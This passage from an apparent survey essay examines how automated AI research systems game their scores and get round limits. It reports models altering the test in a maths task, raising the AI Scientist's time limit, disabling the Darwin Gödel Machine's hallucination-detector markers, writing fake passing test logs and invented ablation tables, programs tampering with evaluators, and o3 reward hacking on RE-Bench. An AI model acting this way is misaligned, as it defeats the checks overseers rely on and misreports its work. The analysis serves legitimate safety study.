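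In one task, the search clearly went beyond tuning. The system had to improve a method that converts long documents into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about a document without having it in the prompt. The method processes each document in chunks, and it was mixing up facts from different chunks. In a run with Claude Opus 5, the system redesigned the network and added training objectives, but accuracy stayed at 51.7 per cent or below. Accuracy rose to 90.8 per cent when the system used the question to decide which chunk's weight changes to apply, and two smaller revisions raised it to 98.0 per cent.

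The complaint fits another task better, in which the system worked on a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In the best run, it raised accuracy on the validation questions from about 52.7 to 71.9 per cent, mostly by combining known techniques and tuning settings. In one case it chose such aggressive settings that training sometimes broke down when the researchers ran the program again. Adding more workers did not reliably help, perhaps because they pursued similar small improvements, though this comparison is tentative because each setup had only three runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on 20 scientific tasks, warns that two runs of the same agent can end with quite different scores even on the same hardware with the same random seeds.

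In a third task, the system had to invent an optimisation method, a procedure that improves a solution by repeated trial. The harness trained each candidate method on problems lasting 50 rounds but scored it on controlling a simulated robot for 2,000 rounds. The design the researchers selected from the Claude run included a step that can't occur in the first 50 rounds, so that step could only have helped with the robot. Lange and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot score influenced the design. But the agents had access to the evaluation program, so they could have planned for the longer test from the start, without any feedback from results.

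The uphill rule also keeps any program that scores higher, however it gets the score. In two of three runs of the mathematics task with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the system changed how the trained model was tested. The original code marked one answer per question, but the new code collected several and marked the most common one, which raises accuracy without improving the training. The system's instructions were to find a better training algorithm, but they did not rule out changing the test. Neither the evaluation program nor the checklist detected the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the programs by hand.

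A score can mislead even when the test is unchanged. Across 70 runs on five other tasks, higher scores tended to go with better marks from the automated reviewer, but the correlation was only 0.44. Lange and colleagues also found that a higher score could hide a loss elsewhere, as when a change improved one measure of accuracy on tables of data but lowered another.

Some builders now let the model run the whole search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) compares this approach with search strategies that people fix in advance, and finds that the model gets better scores at lower cost. This is probably because the model can look at the whole search, whereas a fixed algorithm shows it only a few candidates at a time. People still decide how results are scored, but there is no separate selection rule to inspect.

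## The AI Scientist's edits to its time limit

In some runs of the 2024 AI Scientist, the language model wrote experiment code that did things its builders neither expected nor wanted. Lu and colleagues report that one program kept relaunching itself, another filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and some edits were attempts to lengthen an experiment's time limit. The published evidence supports a more modest account of the time-limit edits than the later news story, in which an AI system rewrote its own code to escape human limits. People who accept the same facts still disagree about how worrying they are.

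### What the model's code did

In one run, the model added a line to the experiment code that started the same program again. The line used `os.system`, a Python function that runs a command and waits for it to finish, so each copy of the program would have stayed open while the next copy ran and started another. Python processes piled up until a person had to intervene. The model had left a note that the edit was meant to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished.

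The program that multiplied was a small training script. The language model was a separate program that the new line did not copy, so this was not an AI making copies of itself.

In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters, after every update step. Researchers keep checkpoints so they can resume training or inspect the network later, but they normally save them only occasionally. Training can take thousands of steps, and if each checkpoint were 100 megabytes, 10,000 steps would fill a terabyte. Lu and colleagues don't explain why the model made this edit.

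Each experiment had a time limit of 7,200 seconds, or two hours. When an experiment ran out of time, the model sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an edit that changed the limit from two hours to four. The model's reason appears in a screenshot that Sakana AI published when it launched the system. It wrote that "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds" and proposed to change the experiment code in one of two ways, neither of which would have shortened the experiment: "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts".

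Lu and colleagues write that this happened "in some cases", but they don't say how often, or how many time-outs the model dealt with by making the experiment smaller. The system produced hundreds of papers in about a week, so a handful of edits could be a small share of the total. The builders also describe attempts to extend the limit, but they don't report any experiment that ran for more than two hours.

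### Conflicting descriptions of the sandbox

A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer, so that faulty or hostile code can do little damage. In 2024, Lu and colleagues attributed the unexpected behaviour to their system's "minimal direct sandboxing". They advised running the system in a container, with most internet access blocked and storage capped. They were also uneasy that it sometimes imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which can contain harmful code.

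*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, gives a different impression. It collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people working on them, and two of its authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also worked on the AI Scientist. The paper describes the AI Scientist as running its code in a "controlled sandbox" with fixed time limits, and quotes that system's authors recalling that it "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer".

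The difference matters because breaking out of a sandbox is much more serious than changing a setting in a program that wasn't sandboxed. The 2024 description seems more reliable. It dates from soon after the runs, and it fits what happened, since a cap on storage could have stopped the checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte, and a cap on the number of processes could have stopped the relaunching program without anyone's help. The 2026 account may be using "sandbox" loosely to mean the machine or folder where the experiments ran.

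"Sneaky" is also a strange word for what the screenshots show, because the model wrote down what it wanted to change and why. Even the AI Scientist team's 2026 account describes such attempts as "easy to spot and patch". None of this is evidence that the model tried to hide an edit.

### Which program the model edited

In its launch announcement, Sakana AI described the system as trying to "modify its own code" and as "modifying and launching its own execution script". The idea then appeared in headlines such as Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations*.

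The AI Scientist consists of a language model, the coding assistant Aider and a harness. The model edited experiment code, as it was set up to do, and nothing in the published record shows a change to any of the system's three parts. The headline is therefore wrong on an important point, although other systems have rewritten the code that makes them work.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published the most careful reconstruction of the incident in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*. Nostalgebraist compared the screenshots with the code Sakana AI had released.

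The released system separates `experiment.py`, the experiment code that Aider edits, from `perform_experiments.py`, the part of the harness that runs the edited script and enforces the time limit. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the AI Scientist cannot change the harness file and may not be able to see it.

The screenshot of the time-limit edit shows a changed line in `experiment.py` that compares the current time with a variable named `og_t0`. The released templates contain the same variable in their timing code, but none of them uses it to stop an experiment that has run too long. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that the screenshot came from an earlier version of the system, in which the experiment code contained its own time limit. If so, the model changed a number in the file it was instructed to edit.

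Another possibility is that the harness enforced the limit all along and the model had added its own check to the experiment code in an earlier edit. Raising the limit in that check to four hours would then have had no effect, because the harness would still have stopped the experiment after two. Under either explanation, the harness itself did not change.

The wording of Aider's prompt offers a simpler explanation for the relaunch. Lu and colleagues print the prompt, which Aider received before each set of experiments. In it, the builders write that after each change "we will run the command" that starts the experiment code, then add in capitals, "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". They meant that the harness would run the script and that any edit had to keep working with that command. nostalgebraist suggests that the model took this as an instruction to make the code issue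 the command itself.

That reading fits the model's note about starting the next experiment automatically. It also suggests that the model misunderstood how the loop worked. Aider edits the script between experiments, so a script that relaunched itself immediately would presumably have repeated the same experiment.

Some of this remains guesswork because nostalgebraist could not match the screenshots to anything in the released experiment logs, and asked Sakana AI for clarification on GitHub, which hosts the code. The missing version might have included a comment with an instruction to leave the limit alone. Dharna and colleagues reprinted the screenshots two years later without identifying the version that produced them. In their caption, they refer to changes to the system's "own execution scripts", but they also place the relaunching line "within the experiment script", which agrees with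 nostalgebraist. Without the full log, nobody outside the project can check what the model tried before it edited the time limit or what it did afterwards.

### A rule of the task or a move within it

nostalgebraist's main objection to the alarming version is that it confuses a rule of the game with a move in the game. A player who breaks a rule has stepped outside what the game allows. A move is one of the choices that the game leaves open.

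Suppose the bakery's recipe has the dough prove for 60 minutes. A loop that tries 90 minutes is making a move, because a baker might want it to vary the proving time. But suppose the baker also needs the chamber back after 60 minutes for the day's bread. That limit is a rule because it protects something outside the experiment, and a loop that extends it has gone beyond its job even if the dough rises higher. Both limits could appear in the program as the number 60, and the loop could not tell them apart unless someone labelled them or put the baker's limit out of the loop's reach.

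Lu and colleagues write of "our imposed time limits", so they clearly meant the two-hour limit to bind the AI Scientist. But if nostalgebraist is right, the limit was presented to the model as an ordinary number in a file full of numbers that it was free to change. None of the known prompts mentions the limit. In that case, the model went against its builders' wishes when it changed the limit, but it didn't disobey any instruction they had given it.

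The status of the time limit is much clearer in other automated scientists. The system in *CodeScientist* (2025) has the same limit, 7,200 seconds for each attempt at an experiment. Its prompt states the limit and warns that the container will stop anything that runs longer. The prompt's instructions are to shrink an experiment that keeps running out of time, for example by using half the data and noting this, without changing the method. A model that tried to raise the limit would be breaking a rule stated in its prompt.

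*Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that runs studies with human participants. Its coding agent sets its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling, so going from two hours to four would be an ordinary decision if the ceiling allowed it. The system also caps storage and checks every library the agent requests, partly to catch harmful ones that use slight misspellings of real libraries' names. These measures also deal with the AI Scientist's other problems.

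A limit matters more when a system can edit its own harness, as the one in *Infinity Machine* (2026) can. Its builders put the spending limits in a protected kernel. Once an agent has spent its allowance, the kernel stops it at its next call to the language model. The kernel also rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files. This works whether or not the model understands or respects the limit.

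Dharna and colleagues would probably put less weight on the distinction. They argue from many cases that systems under pressure to achieve a goal treat guardrails "not as rules but as just another part of the environment". In one case, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep plasma stable in a fusion reactor. The controller succeeded partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy strain on the machine. Human engineers knew not to use the coils that way, but nobody had built that restriction into the controller's training. The team removed those coils from its options and retrained it.

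The fusion controller and the AI Scientist both broke a rule that people had not written down, but for different reasons. Training reinforced the controller's use of the coils because it helped to earn reward. The AI Scientist's builders used existing language models and did not train them on the outcomes of the experiments, so a run could teach the model that longer limits helped only through text in its prompt. Whatever inclined it to raise the limit came from its earlier training or from how the harness presented the problem.

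### How the harness invited the edit

According to Yamada and colleagues, Aider had to handle a time-out like any other error, by writing a patch based on the failing code and the error message.

The two obvious ways to fix a time-out are to make the program do less work or to give it more time. Giving it more time is often right. For example, a program that gives up on a download after ten seconds may need thirty on a slow connection. The model had presumably seen many such repairs in its training text, and nothing in the error message would have indicated that this limit was different.

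Raising the limit by changing one number is also much easier than deciding how to shorten an experiment without spoiling the comparison. The AI Scientist was poor at that sort of judgement. Beel and colleagues concluded from their independent test that it "cannot critically assess its own results".

If the harness was enforcing the limit, the edit would not even have let the experiment finish, because the next attempt would have run for another two hours and failed in the same way. A message explaining that the experiment had used up its allotted time, and asking for a smaller one, would have pointed the model towards the repair that the builders wanted. The prompt in *CodeScientist* does roughly this.

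### Seeking resources or fixing an error

Mowshowitz reads the incident as an early, harmless example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power, because those means are useful for almost anything. He sums up the three behaviours as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself", all to write a science paper.

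The argument for instrumental convergence requires only that a model have a goal and face an obstacle. The model need not want resources for their own sake or resent its limits. Nobody asked the AI Scientist to get more computing time, but more time would have helped it finish, so it tried to get more. Anyone who expected instrumental convergence in capable systems would expect the first examples to be crude and easy to spot. Mowshowitz was glad to see one before such behavior could do harm.

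The time-limit edits fit this reading fairly well, but the other two behaviours don't. Saving every checkpoint used up storage without bringing the paper any closer to completion, and nostalgebraist dismisses it as plain waste. A system that was gathering resources would end up with something it could use, but saving the checkpoints only filled the disk. The relaunching program also used computing power without advancing the research.

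The AI Scientist paper, as quoted by Dharna and colleagues, presents the relaunch and the longer time limit as two ways to run code for longer. But the two changes come from separate runs, and the model gave a different purpose for each. If one had failed and the model had then tried the other, that would be real evidence of a goal behind both, because the model would have found two ways around the same obstacle.

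Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, was more cautious about the time-limit edit because he thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was doing. A commenter on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* replied that the models behind the AI Scientist were generally bad at situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. Sandberg also compared the system to EURISKO, a discovery program from the late 1970s, and remarked that self-modifying systems are hard to keep stable. That comparison is weaker if the AI Scientist never modified itself.

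Another commenter had seen junior engineers make the same kind of edit. When a test fails, an inexperienced programmer may raise its time limit or change what it checks without good reason, because they think the task is to make the test pass rather than to find out whether the code works. The commenter thought the AI Scientist's notes also sounded like someone with a shallow grasp of the task doing the first thing that came to mind.

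Another detail in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates. In every run that produced a paper from that template, the model fixed the error, which the researchers considered a pleasant surprise. Only the builders knew that the missing folder was a mistake and the time limit was deliberate. Both were obstacles to getting the code to run, and the model removed the first and tried to remove the second.

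An early version of the prompt for writing up results told the system always to include ablations. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of them. Like the longer time limit, the invented table satisfied the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. Lu and colleagues solved the problem by telling the system to include only results it had observed, which is a small piece of evidence that the model would follow a rule once somebody stated it.

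I think the model was more likely making a shallow repair, but that does not show that the system had no goal.

A system that keeps changing code until an error disappears is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but its goal is much narrower than the one in Mowshowitz's account. The goal is to get this script to run without errors, and it need not involve computing power in general.

To pass Kenton and colleagues' test, the model would also have to leave the time limit unchanged if it learned that the harness would stop the experiment anyway. The published screenshots show only one choice in one situation, so they can't show whether it would.

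### Whether the motive matters

The commenter who compared the system to a junior engineer did not find this entirely reassuring. People had set a limit, and the system tried to remove it because it stood in the way. On this view, the behaviour is misaligned (at odds with what people wanted) whether or not the model understood the limit.

There is a good case for this, because people who set limits on a machine usually care about what it does, and a machine can fill a disk through a misunderstanding as effectively as through a plan. A system that treats every obstacle as a fault will eventually meet an obstacle that is there for safety. Better programming skill would not necessarily help, since a more skilled system with the same misunderstanding would reach limits that the 2024 system could not. Sandberg also worries that researchers exploring what a system can do may get used to running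 it with few safeguards, and he points out that adding security to ordinary computers after the fact has proved very hard.

The argument justifies strict containment, which Lu and colleagues themselves recommended. But the motive still matters because it affects which remedies will work. A sentence in the prompt should stop most of the edits if the model misunderstood its task, but if it was pursuing more computing time, the same sentence might only lead it to look for that time another way.

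Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same model the same slow experiments with no mention of the limit, with a statement that the limit is fixed, or with a statement of the reason for it. They could also vary whether the limit sits in the experiment code or in the harness, and count how often the model shortens the experiment, reports that it cannot finish, or tries to gain more time. A model that had merely misread the task should mostly shorten its experiments once it was told the rule. A model that was trying to gain more time might start a background process that outlived the main program, or split a long run into pieces that each stayed under two hours. Splitting the run could be legitimate if the limit existed only to catch frozen programs, so the researchers would have to explain the limit's purpose before counting this as a violation.

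## FunSearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI Scientist's model lengthened a time limit without the system selecting that edit over others for its score. FunSearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine work mainly by such selection. They produce many programs, score them and build new ones mostly on the high scorers. In both systems, some programs got high scores by defeating the test. A model that was trying to cheat could write such a program, but so could one that wasn't, if it wrote enough programs and the system kept those that defeated the test by accident.

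### How FunSearch works

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in December 2023. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe its results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues give the cap set problem as their main example in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave the grid at one edge and re-enter at the opposite one also count. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. FunSearch needs problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as large cap sets are.

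A person writes an evaluator, which checks that no three points are on a line and returns the number of points as the score. The person also writes a skeleton program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the short function that sets the priorities. The first version gives every point a priority of zero.

Each turn of the loop has four steps.

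1. The harness draws two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. Below them it adds the heading of a version 2 that nobody has written yet.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs it. The harness discards the new version if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.

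The database is divided into "islands", and the two versions in a prompt always come from the same one. Periodically, the harness clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from settling too early on a single idea.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and its parameters stayed fixed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from it. They preferred a fast model to a better one, and found that the results did not depend much on the model. They thought the model contributed little knowledge of the problem and served as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

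FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in dimensions three to seven. In dimension eight, it found one with 512 points, when the previous best had 496. The size of the largest cap set in dimension n grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is a constant whose exact value is unknown. FunSearch raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the upper bound of 2.756. People contributed to the improved bound by noticing a symmetry in one of the programs and restricting the search to symmetric solutions, which let it reach much larger cases.

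### Programs that interfered with the evaluator

Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs raised their scores by interfering with the evaluator. Some changed data the scoring code relied on, and others returned unusual outputs that the code mishandled. One program found the correct answer that the evaluator kept in memory for comparison and changed it to make it easier to match. The cap set evaluator has no stored answer, so that case presumably came from another problem. Novikov doesn't say how often this happened.

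Programs that exploited the evaluator could have emerged even if the model had no information that there was one. Suppose one new program in 10,000 happens to disturb the scoring in a way that raises its own score. A million samples would include about 100 of these. The harness would put them into later prompts because of their high scores, and the model would write variations on them.

The bakery's loop could go wrong in the same way. While tidying the experiment code, the model might move the camera a centimetre closer to the dough. The dough would look taller, so the loop would keep that version and build on it. After 20 rounds the camera might be almost touching the dough, and the bread would be no better.

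Selection can do this without any language model. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. One circuit got a nearly perfect score but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. In another case, researchers wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it lasted. These organisms were small programs changed by random mutation, even though their behaviour looks like deception.

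### A goal outside the model

FunSearch's model had no memory between calls. In each call, it received two functions and wrote a third. The prompt showed which of the two had scored higher, but not the scores. Those two functions were the model's only trace of earlier calls, so it could not have followed a plan from one call to the next.

The loop as a whole did favour some outcomes over others. If somebody reversed the evaluator to reward small sets, the model would still be just as likely to write any particular version 2 when given the same two functions in the same order. But over many rounds, the database would fill up with programs that build small sets. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a single call to the model is not an agent, but the loop is a good candidate, like the training process in reinforcement learning.

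The model supplied some of the direction. People usually number their programs so that later versions are better, and a model trained on their code would tend to continue any trend from version 0 to version 1. But the evaluator's scores determined the order of the programs. If it had scored smaller sets higher, the order would have been reversed, and the model would have continued the opposite trend.

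In FunSearch, the evaluator and the database held the lasting state that Bengio and colleagues expect of a goal-directed system. People wrote the evaluator, so the goal was easy to find and read, which is rarely true of a goal inside a language model. However, reading the goal did not reveal every way to satisfy it. The purpose of the cap set evaluator is obvious from a few lines of code, but those lines don't describe the surrounding computer, which a program may also be able to change.

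FunSearch's loop has no foresight, so it might seem odd to call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues' mouse turns round as soon as it knows the odds have changed, whereas FunSearch would have to write and test programs first. That makes it a slow and wasteful way of pursuing a goal, though the slowness matters less when each attempt takes little computation and the loop can make a million of them.

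### AlphaEvolve and more capable proposers

Google DeepMind followed FunSearch in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which keeps the same basic loop but relies much more on the language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that FunSearch changed one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed millions of samples and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change a whole file of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, gives the model more context and does better with the strongest models. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

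In most of those experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a mathematical object within a fixed time, rather than programs that build one directly. Each new program searched for an improvement on the best object found so far. The loop therefore chose among search methods, using the same kind of score as before.

Rare accidents are less likely to appear in thousands of samples than in a million. If one program in 10,000 were an accident, a run of 5,000 would more often than not contain none. Yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, describes gaming as a frequent type of failure. One program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. A second AI system checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new ones kept turning up. One mathematician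 said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

It seems unlikely that a model would redefine the length of a list by accident. But it could have written the trick for some other reason, and the quotation doesn't include the model's explanation.

The larger edits may also be part of the cause. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using such loops to speed up computer systems, found that score-gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. A model that can rewrite a whole file can exploit more of it deliberately or break more of it by mistake, so this finding fits either explanation.

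### A coding agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, which headlines wrongly claimed the AI Scientist did. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

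The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and the code that connects them. In each round the harness picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark tests, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The harness tests the copy and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. The language model's parameters don't change, and the agents cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

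Unlike a hill-climbing algorithm, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents that score worse than their parents, and any agent in its archive has some chance of becoming a parent. Selection works mainly through how often each agent is chosen as a parent. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in the researchers' sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as a tool for replacing part of a file instead of all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

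Two comparisons suggest that both self-editing and the archive helped. When the original agent, rather than improved agents, made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder.

The improvements also carried over to tests that played no part in the selection, so selecting for a high score had made the agents better at coding, not just at one test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during the search, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of a SWE-bench sample and the first agent solved 19.0 per cent.

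Later systems have changed how selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, also allows changes to the procedure for making changes.

### The experiment on invented tool use

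Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude's prompt became very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example from Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the model wrote a log showing that all the software tests had passed, though it had never run them. The false log became part of the prompt for its next steps, so the model went on as if its code had passed.

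In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this. They gave each agent three SWE-bench tasks and scored it from 0 to 2, with higher scores for not inventing tool use and for using real tools throughout. To detect invented tool use, they had the harness add special markers to the record whenever an agent used a real tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

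The experiment ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 with no sign of gaming, and changes in its lineage had removed invented tool calls from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but the second had stopped the agent from recording the markers that the detector checked for. The model could still invent tool use without lowering its score. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the changes, because the archive records every edit and its ancestry.

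This case is more serious than the AI Scientist's time-limit edits because the agent went against an explicit instruction, but it is unclear whether the agent was trying to fool the detector. A comment in the edited code gives the purpose as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. The comment shows that the model knew it was replacing the markers, but the model may not have known how this would affect the score, since the checking code was hidden.

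A pure accident is less likely here than in FunSearch because there were fewer attempts. If one edit in 10,000 disabled the detector, the chance of at least one such edit among 150 new agents would be about 1.5 per cent. But the true rate could be much higher. The researchers had asked the agents to solve a problem that involved records of tool use, so the agents were likely to edit the recording code, and a careless edit could easily remove the markers.

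Zhang and colleagues also mention that gaming happened more often when they did not hide the checking code. Selection worked the same way in both versions, so the difference must have come from the proposals. The visible code may have exposed a shortcut, and it may also have given the model more code to change by mistake. They don't report how often gaming happened in either version, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

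### The loop or the proposer

In FunSearch, the loop supplied most of the direction. With today's stronger models, much ordinary success comes from the model proposing the programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two methods. One asks a model for many separate programs and picks the best at the end, and the other shows the model a random choice of its earlier working programs. Neither uses scores to decide what the model sees next, and both were competitive with more elaborate systems. In the tests in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), however, favouring high-scoring programs as parents consistently beat always starting from the original program.

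Part of the disagreement may be about how many tokens each method uses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The margins were larger when the paper repeated three of the tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the value of selection depends on the model as well as the task.

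They also ran the winning programs again to see whether they had done the job.

| Task | What the scorer let through | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Data broadcasting | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Data broadcasting | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Language-model serving | 2 per cent of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
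| Circle packing | Nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the two mathematical tasks checked the programs' output, and no run gamed them. Selection can favor programs that exploit a loophole only if the scorer has one.

The scheduling task shows most clearly what selection adds. One program got about five times the normal score by scheduling almost nothing. Apparently none of the 8,000 independent programs used this trick, since evolution could not have led by a factor of five if one had. But there are too few discoveries to show that selection makes a model more inclined to cheat. The trick appeared in three of 120 runs, each with 200 proposals, which is one discovery per 8,000 proposals. If independent programs used the trick at the same rate, a set of 8,000 would contain no examples about 37 per cent of the time.

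After the discovery, the trick spread. In one run, the 69 top programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got the inflated score. Independent sampling cannot spread a trick like this, because no program affects the next one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same danger and uses a separate agent to inspect each program that passes evaluation. Programs that appear to cheat cannot become parents.

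Some of the exploits that spread need no ingenuity. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used an evolutionary loop to write programs that choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check whether programs stayed within the memory budget, and the loop selected one that did nothing. A model could easily write that program by mistake, and it looked like a success only because of the scoring.

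Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the search in three ways with the same model and the same scorer, which would have a known loophole. In the first, high-scoring programs would go back into the prompt as usual. In the second, the model would write every program independently. In the third, the model would see earlier programs, but the harness would shuffle their scores before choosing which ones to show. Each version would run once with the scoring code visible to the model and once with it hidden, and every run would have the same number of proposals.

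The researchers would then have to count new discoveries of the loophole separately from copies of programs that already used it. If discoveries are accidental, they should be about equally rare in all three versions, and copies should take over only where selection uses the true scores. If the model can identify the loophole, discoveries should appear even among the independent programs and become much more common when the scoring code is visible.

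A third possible result is that discoveries of the loophole become more frequent as a search with true scores goes on, even after the researchers remove every program that already uses it. The model would then be learning something from the search's history that made it look for a way round the test, and neither the loop nor the proposer alone would explain the gaming.

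## How often research agents game their scores

Most reports of gaming in evolutionary loops are anecdotes, with no count of the honest runs. Since 2025, several groups have given agents the same research tasks many times and counted how often the agents gamed the score. The rates range from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending heavily on whether the agent could read the scoring code, what the instructions prohibited and what the researchers counted as gaming.

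### RE-Bench and METR's counts

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Each task gives the agent a starting solution and several hours to improve it. In most tasks the agent can run the scoring program at any time, so it works in a closed loop. Two of the tasks are scored on speed. In one, the agent has to make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing the resulting model. In the other, it has to write fast code for a graphics processor. Speed scores are easy to game because a program that skips the work also finishes sooner.

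In June 2025, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes reported in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that o3, a model OpenAI had trained heavily by reinforcement learning, gamed the score in 39 of METR's 128 RE-Bench runs (30 per cent). On HCAST, METR's larger set of general software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent). METR built both sets to measure ability, without planting any shortcuts, and uses both in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). On RE-Bench's fine-tuning task o3 gamed the score in every run, so the 30 per cent is an average over tasks with very different rates.

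METR also asked o3 whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no all ten times. The model could evidently tell that people would object, but this doesn't prove it did so while working, since the direct question may have prompted the judgement.

Models cheated about forty times as often on RE-Bench's research tasks as on general software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that a model can usually read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, and so see exactly what earns points, but usually can't on the software tasks. The gap therefore doesn't show that research itself makes a model that much more likely to cheat. Visible checking code had a similar effect on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

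It could also matter that a software task is finished once the program works, while an RE-Bench score can nearly always go a little higher. Researchers may also catch more of the gaming on RE-Bench, because an impossibly fast training run is easier to notice than a falsely passed test. Comparing the two rates therefore can't show how much of the gaming comes from the research loop itself.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

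For *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what to look for. Each agent must write a program that predicts one column of a table from the others. The agent edits a single file, scores it with an evaluator marked "Do not modify", keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until its time runs out. Because the shortcuts are in the data, an agent can leave the evaluator unchanged and still get a misleading score. The researchers then test the final program on fresh data without the shortcut.

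In the bakery version of one of the three tasks, each row describes a loaf, with 50 measurements of the dough and the name of the oven. Some ovens make every loaf rise higher, for reasons the measurements don't capture. The training data contain four loaves from every oven in the public test, so a program can look up how high each oven's loaves usually rise.

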